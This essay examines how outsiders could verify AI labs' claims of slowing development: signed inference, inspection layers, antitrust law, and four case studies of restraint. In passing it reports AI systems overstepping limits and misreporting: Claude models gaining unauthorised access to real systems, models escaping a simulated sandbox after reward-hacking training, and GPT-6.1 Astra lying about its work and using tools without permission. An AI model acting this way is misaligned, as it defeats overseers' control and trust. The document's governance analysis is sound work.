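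Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to specific weights. The commitment appears in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. They discussed three ways to show which weights produced an output. Confidential computing is fairly fast, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping the weights secret, but producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. Re-running a sample of answers takes less computation than a proof, but a trusted party must be able to use the weights and reproduce the outputs closely enough.

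Verifiable inference could help an evaluator confirm that the model a lab sells is the one the evaluator tested. It could also help check Anthropic's 14-day wait. If every answer used in the company's capability research had to carry a signature, an evaluator could look for answers that came from the new model before the wait ended. But the company could evade this check by running another copy of the model that doesn't sign its answers. Anthropic's prototype would therefore be weak evidence of restraint unless somebody also accounted for the company's chips.

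### What is ready

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a plan for agreements between countries, covering work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work is genuine and follows the rules, that the known data centres do nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. A cheater will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95% chance of finding false logs but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, a rational cheater builds the data centre, so the real chance of detection is about 20%.

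For this reason the plan has six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security | Signed records made inside the chips | Current chips are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that machines exchange | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Comparisons of physical measurements with declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
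| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Informants and intercepted communications | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Without substantial research, cheaters could probably get around the three technical layers, although Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. They recommend developing and piloting the technology, then having world-class experts attack it, and only then manufacturing it widely. The main text gives no dates for these stages.

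Automation most threatens the verification layers that are closest to being ready, because it reduces the number of people who need to know about a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of either size would have many potential whistleblowers. Rival labs also lack the intelligence agencies that governments could use.

In other respects, American labs have an easier problem than rival governments. Baker and colleagues assume that a government might direct its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers to deceive inspectors together. Two American labs, however, might both trust Nvidia's chips or a cloud company's usage records. This would be harder when the supplier is also a competitor. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and rents them to Anthropic, but also trains frontier models itself.

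Engineers have so far built only small systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot system for re-running AI work, which combines network taps with a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put measuring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has also supplied equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a November study based on measurements from an H200. Both companies hope to supply verification technology, so the red team's published failures will be more informative than the companies' own descriptions. Expanding from a few racks to a frontier lab's hundreds of thousands of chips would bring problems that the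 pilots cannot reveal, such as faulty sensors and constant changes to the hardware.

### The comparison with arms control

For about two decades after 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile. This let them confirm that no banned missiles were leaving, without revealing everything about how the permitted ones worked. Checks between labs have much the same purpose. Baker and colleagues also started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections.

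The comparison with missile inspections works best for chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. But chips have many more uses than missiles, so inspectors have to know what the chips did as well as where they are. The comparison works badly for models, because a lab can copy a model in minutes and deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist.

A lab may also be able to spread a training run across many small sites, which would be hard to do with a missile factory. Baker and colleagues note that this makes hidden clusters harder for inspectors to find, but that tracking chips from manufacture onward and encouraging whistleblowers could still work.

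Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing, a problem that limits on warheads don't have. Suppose researchers reduce the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years, and inspectors might then fail to notice it. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent a particular capability forever, but could help the world understand the newest models, and prepare defences against them, before others can build similar ones. This limitation matters less for pacing, which is only meant to buy time, than for a permanent ban.

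Nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods. In August the think tank IFP recommended that the US government use its existing talks with China on AI to start preparing verification measures, so that the measures would be available if the two countries later wanted an agreement.

### The antitrust obstacle

Even with a perfect technical check, American labs might not be allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn some kinds automatically. These normally include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks like one.

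Felstead shows how the legal risk depends on the scheme's design. In a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a formal pact, a court might condemn it without considering its benefits. Each lab could instead contract separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but a failed test at one lab would still restrict another lab's output.

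Features such as verification and penalties for cheating would make a pact between labs more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A check that reveals only whether a lab complied would limit the exchange of commercial secrets, which is a separate antitrust concern, but the competitors would still have agreed to produce less.

Safety may not be an adequate defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe, but a lab's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. Nine days after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that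 an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers.

In the September essay, Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because market leaders could use a joint slowdown to protect their lead and keep prices high.

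In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with a much narrower scope, which would let AI developers share information about threats and coordinate their defences. The announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), lists the theft of models, cyberattacks and the loss of control over advanced AI among the risks the bill covers. Labs might argue that a joint pause after a serious incident was a response to a loss of control. But the announcement does not mention agreements on the general pace of development, and the bill would still forbid anticompetitive conduct unrelated to genuine security threats.

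Senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A House amendment from June (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require anyone claiming its exemption to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. A lab that gained commercially from a slowdown could find this difficult.

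Regulators could reduce some of the uncertainty without a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that they explain when they would weigh a safety pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. Such guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

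Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. It would avoid the antitrust problem because labs that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. The same would be true of Amodei's proposal for a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models in capability research. Labs would not have to inspect one another either, because the government could appoint inspectors with the power to demand records that a competitor can only ask for.

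## Four claims of restraint examined

No inspector with the power to demand records has checked any lab's claim of restraint so far, so outsiders have to judge these claims on weaker evidence. The four best-known cases are a model that Anthropic withheld in 2022, a model that it announced but restricted in April 2026, the training that Anthropic and OpenAI say they slowed last summer, and a model that OpenAI cancelled in September. The same five questions apply to each: what the lab claimed, what outsiders could see at the time, what else could explain the lab's actions, what independent evidence came later, and how much outsiders should change their beliefs.

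Outsiders can usually establish what a lab did more easily than why it did it. The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely it is that the lab held back mainly for the safety reason it gave. Each starts from an even chance.

### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic says it had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and chose not to release it. NDTV reports that Amodei told the story on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him at greater length. He says Anthropic feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once ChatGPT was out, he judged that the race had begun anyway, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. He thinks that "probably the world gained a few months", and that waiting clearly hurt the company's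 business.

Anthropic had told the story before the podcast, in a March 2023 essay on its core views about AI safety, which seems to be the earliest public version. The company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The essay appeared just as the company began to sell the model, so it was also good publicity, but it shows that Amodei did not make up the story years later.

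In 2022, outsiders could have learned that there was anything to hold back from only one source, a paper on training a chat assistant from human feedback. Anthropic researchers published it in April, more than seven months before ChatGPT was released. The paper is good evidence that the company had a working assistant, because nobody could have backdated it. It does not show that anyone at Anthropic considered releasing the assistant as a product and decided against it.

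The delay has good commercial explanations. Anthropic was about a year old and had no product, and serving a chatbot to millions of people takes chips and staff that a small research company may not have. It also had little immediate need for revenue. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in the company through his firm FTX. And hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly. The delay looks very expensive now, but it was a costly signal only if Anthropic expected it to be expensive, and in the summer of 2022 the company may have thought it was giving up rather little.

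It is also unclear how much the delay achieved. Some observers have speculated that OpenAI employees heard about Claude and hurried to release ChatGPT. Nobody has produced good evidence for this, but if it is true, Anthropic's model sped up the race even though it was not on sale.

A lab that holds back without telling anyone gains no goodwill at the time, so it has less reason to pretend. But the lab also chooses which old decisions to talk about later, and it is unlikely to volunteer the ones in which it hurried. If a lab that held back out of caution would leave this record with probability 0.9, and a lab that was merely unready to sell would leave it with probability 0.45, the record raises the probability that the stated reason is true from 50% to 67%. No independent evidence about the motive has appeared since, and it would now have to come from dated internal messages or from people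 who witnessed the decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's second case was public from the start. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was a major advance in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It therefore offered the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free usage.

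Anyone could see that the model was not on general sale. The restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block prohibited cyber activity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards, only to selected partners.

Most outsiders could not check whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the claims seemed overhyped. The sceptic complained that people could not evaluate the model themselves and that it was unclear what part humans had played in its discoveries. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made an alarmed video about the model within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*,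 he later estimated a 50% chance that people had overstated its abilities.

If they had, the restriction might have been a form of advertising, because calling a product too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive. A shortage of chips could also explain the restriction, since a lab that could not serve such an expensive model to millions of customers might prefer to call the limit a precaution. The free usage makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a few dozen partners need far fewer chips than the public would.

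Independent evidence about the danger came fairly soon. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in simulated attacks that take many steps.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) is the most thorough review of the public evidence. It separates two abilities that the announcement had mentioned together. An attacker needs both discovery, which is finding a weakness in a program, and exploitation, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack.

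For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its capability index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called just as good, was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the confusion arose because testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic's partners received in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the older tests, which hid the difference between them.

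The evidence on discovery is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had just received a lot of free usage and were searching much harder, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the project's earlier AI tools.

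So Anthropic exaggerated less than the sceptics suspected, though it had a stronger case on exploitation than on discovery. A real danger makes it less necessary to explain the restriction as advertising, though it does not prove that danger was the reason. The June launch also fits Anthropic's account, because the company put a similar model on general sale once it had safeguards for it. But a lab waiting for more chips might have launched at the same time, and would probably have added the safeguards anyway. If test results this favourable to Anthropic's account had a 90% chance of occurring when danger was the main reason and a 30% chance when it was not, they would raise belief in the stated reason from 50% to 75%.

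Anthropic did not claim to have slowed development, and none of this is evidence that it did. Its staff were using the model before the announcement, and nine weeks later the company had a successor modestly better at cyber tasks.

### Slower reinforcement learning, summer 2026

In August 2026, both leading labs said they had delayed reinforcement learning. This case is the closest of the four to pacing, and outsiders could see the least of it.

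On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the top level in its safety framework. It also said it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

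Anthropic published its account on 31 August, after most of its own pause was over. The pause followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest planned run; Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models; cyber evaluations of those models |
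| How long | Two weeks; until 28 August; until each job met the rules | "Several weeks" for the environments; a brief pause for in-house evaluations |
| What continued | Smaller-scale training, and Astra work that met the rules | Reinforcement learning in other environments |
| Still on hold at the last update | Some smaller experimental runs | Some high-risk environments |
| Computing power affected | Not stated | Not stated |

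OpenAI gave more dates than Anthropic, but neither company said how much training it would otherwise have done. OpenAI did not say when the hold on its largest run began, so outsiders know only that it lasted more than ten days. OpenAI gave one figure for the burden of its new precautions: monitoring takes about 20% of the computing used by the activity it covers. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, notes that this is not 20% of everything OpenAI runs internally, but still calls it a substantial tax.

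Others described the pauses more broadly than the labs did. TIME titled Heath's (2026) report *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and its summary said the company had paused "frontier training efforts", although the pause did not cover pretraining. By December, OpenAI was saying that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later company post. If the summary is accurate, the claim had lost most of its qualifications in under four months, and the August wording is the version to check.

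What the labs said publicly was a poor guide to what they did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet Anthropic described its own pause as one of the changes it had made in the month to 31 August. A pause of several weeks within that month would very probably have been under way when the company said this. Outsiders comparing the two labs in mid-August would have credited only OpenAI with restraint.

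Almost any company would stop and repair its systems after its software had broken into someone else's. That ordinary explanation accounts for much of what both labs did. OpenAI may also have had less choice than the word "pacing" implies. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. California's SB 53 requires large labs to follow their published frameworks, so part of the pause may have been a legal duty. (It was a partial pause even so, and whether it satisfied the framework depends on how one reads "development".)

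A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation. OpenAI ran short and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But this happened in September because of demand for Astra, which OpenAI had not yet launched when it paused training.

For Anthropic, the pause was partly quality control. In April it had already frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Fixing such faults improves the product but also removes a danger. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, the model tended to break out of a simulated sandbox and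 attack simulated outside systems. Outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more to Anthropic.

No evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed the dates or length of either pause. Anthropic planned to work with METR on a review of the incidents, not of the pause. METR's later measurement of Anthropic's pace covers too long a period to reveal a pause of a few weeks. The records that METR is studying at OpenAI might show when the largest run stopped and restarted, but checking those dates is not METR's task.

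Outsiders could observe the launch that followed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI was releasing the model to selected organisations immediately and to paying customers within days. That was 16 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, and less than four weeks after it first said that Astra might be critically dangerous. The speed does not contradict OpenAI's statements, since it had promised to resume when its safeguards were ready, but it suggests that the pause delayed the launch by weeks, not months.

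The pauses very probably happened. Hundreds of people at each company would have noticed whether their training jobs stopped, and a false statement could lead to an investigation under SB 53. The stated reason for pausing is harder to believe fully. If a lab that puts safety first would have paused with probability 0.9, and a lab that only needed to clean up after a breach would have paused with probability 0.6, then a pause should raise a reader's belief that the lab puts safety first from 50% to only 60%.

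### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) says the launch had been days or weeks away. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

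This claim is unusually specific. OpenAI named a model, a planned month of release and two faults, measured against an earlier model that anybody can use. It also admitted that weeks of further work had made its product less honest, which reflects badly on the company. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date. One of its tests tempted models to attack security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra never did. A company that only wanted its tests to flatter its products would be unlikely to have announced a decline the same month.

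The Journal got the story first, with OpenAI's cooperation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper an interview, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision the same day. Nearly everything the public knows about the model therefore comes from OpenAI. The Journal also reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, so some employees could contradict the company if its explanation were false.

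News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. The Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) made it sound more like a postponement. OpenAI's next Astra release, in November, was a different model, GPT-6.2, which supports the Journal's account.

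That release is also the best evidence of how much the decision set OpenAI back. OpenAI gave up an October launch and had a successor on sale in November, so customers waited at most two months. It may not have lost much training either. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an early September commentary on the first model's safety tests, claimed that version 6.1 already existed and that most of its training took about a week. If so, OpenAI lost much less by cancelling the model than it would have lost by cancelling GPT-4 in 2023, when it had no replacement close to ready.

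A lab that cared only about sales might have made the same choice. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or uses tools without permission, and a company that expects a better model within weeks loses little by skipping a bad one. Politics may also have played a part. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, when a show of caution would have been useful. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. There is no sign that officials asked for anything similar with GPT-6.1, but the earlier request shows that labs sometimes slow a release because the government asked them to.

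Outsiders have no independent evidence about the cancelled model, GPT-6.1. They can test GPT-6.2, released in November, and find that it behaves well, but they would need access to GPT-6.1 to know whether that model behaved worse. Cancelling the release also doesn't mean that staff stopped using the model. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as in its products. An evaluator could ask whether GPT-6.1 did any research work after 28 September, and in particular whether it helped build GPT-6.2.

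The decision to cancel the model deserves somewhat more credit than the summer's pauses because it was specific, embarrassing and fairly cheap. If a restrained lab would have cancelled such a model with probability 0.9 and a purely commercial one with probability 0.4, the cancellation raises the probability that the stated reason is true from 50% to 69%.

### How the cases compare

| Evidence | First Claude | Mythos Preview | Slower training | GPT-6.1 Astra |
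|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the lab disclosed it | After the delay | At the start | OpenAI during its restrictions, Anthropic mostly afterwards | Days or weeks before the planned launch |
| What outsiders could see | No product, and one research paper | A model they could not buy | Almost nothing | A launch that did not happen |
| Dates and amounts | Approximate dates | Nine weeks | Some dates, no amount of training | A planned month of release |
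| Independent tests | None of the decision | AI Security Institute, partner organisations and Epoch AI's review | None of the pauses | None published |
| Likely cost to the lab | Large in hindsight, unclear in 2022 | Nine weeks of wider sales, and free usage | Weeks of delay, and extra monitoring | At most two months of sales |
| Belief in the stated reason, from 50% | 67% | 75% | 60% | 69% |

The restriction of Mythos Preview is the best supported of the four claims. The public could see that Anthropic was withholding the model, and outsiders had used it and could say whether it was dangerous. In the other three cases, the evidence that would settle the matter is still inside the lab. Moderate changes to the invented probabilities would not alter the ranking, because it rests mainly on those outside tests.

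This case is also the least informative about the pace of AI development, since Anthropic kept using and improving its models throughout. The slower training over the summer matters much more for pacing, but the public has only the companies' word for it. Some of their claims would be quite easy to check. OpenAI has said that its largest run restarted on 28 August, and an evaluator with the job logs could confirm that date, find out when the hold began, and publish both without revealing anything about how the model works.
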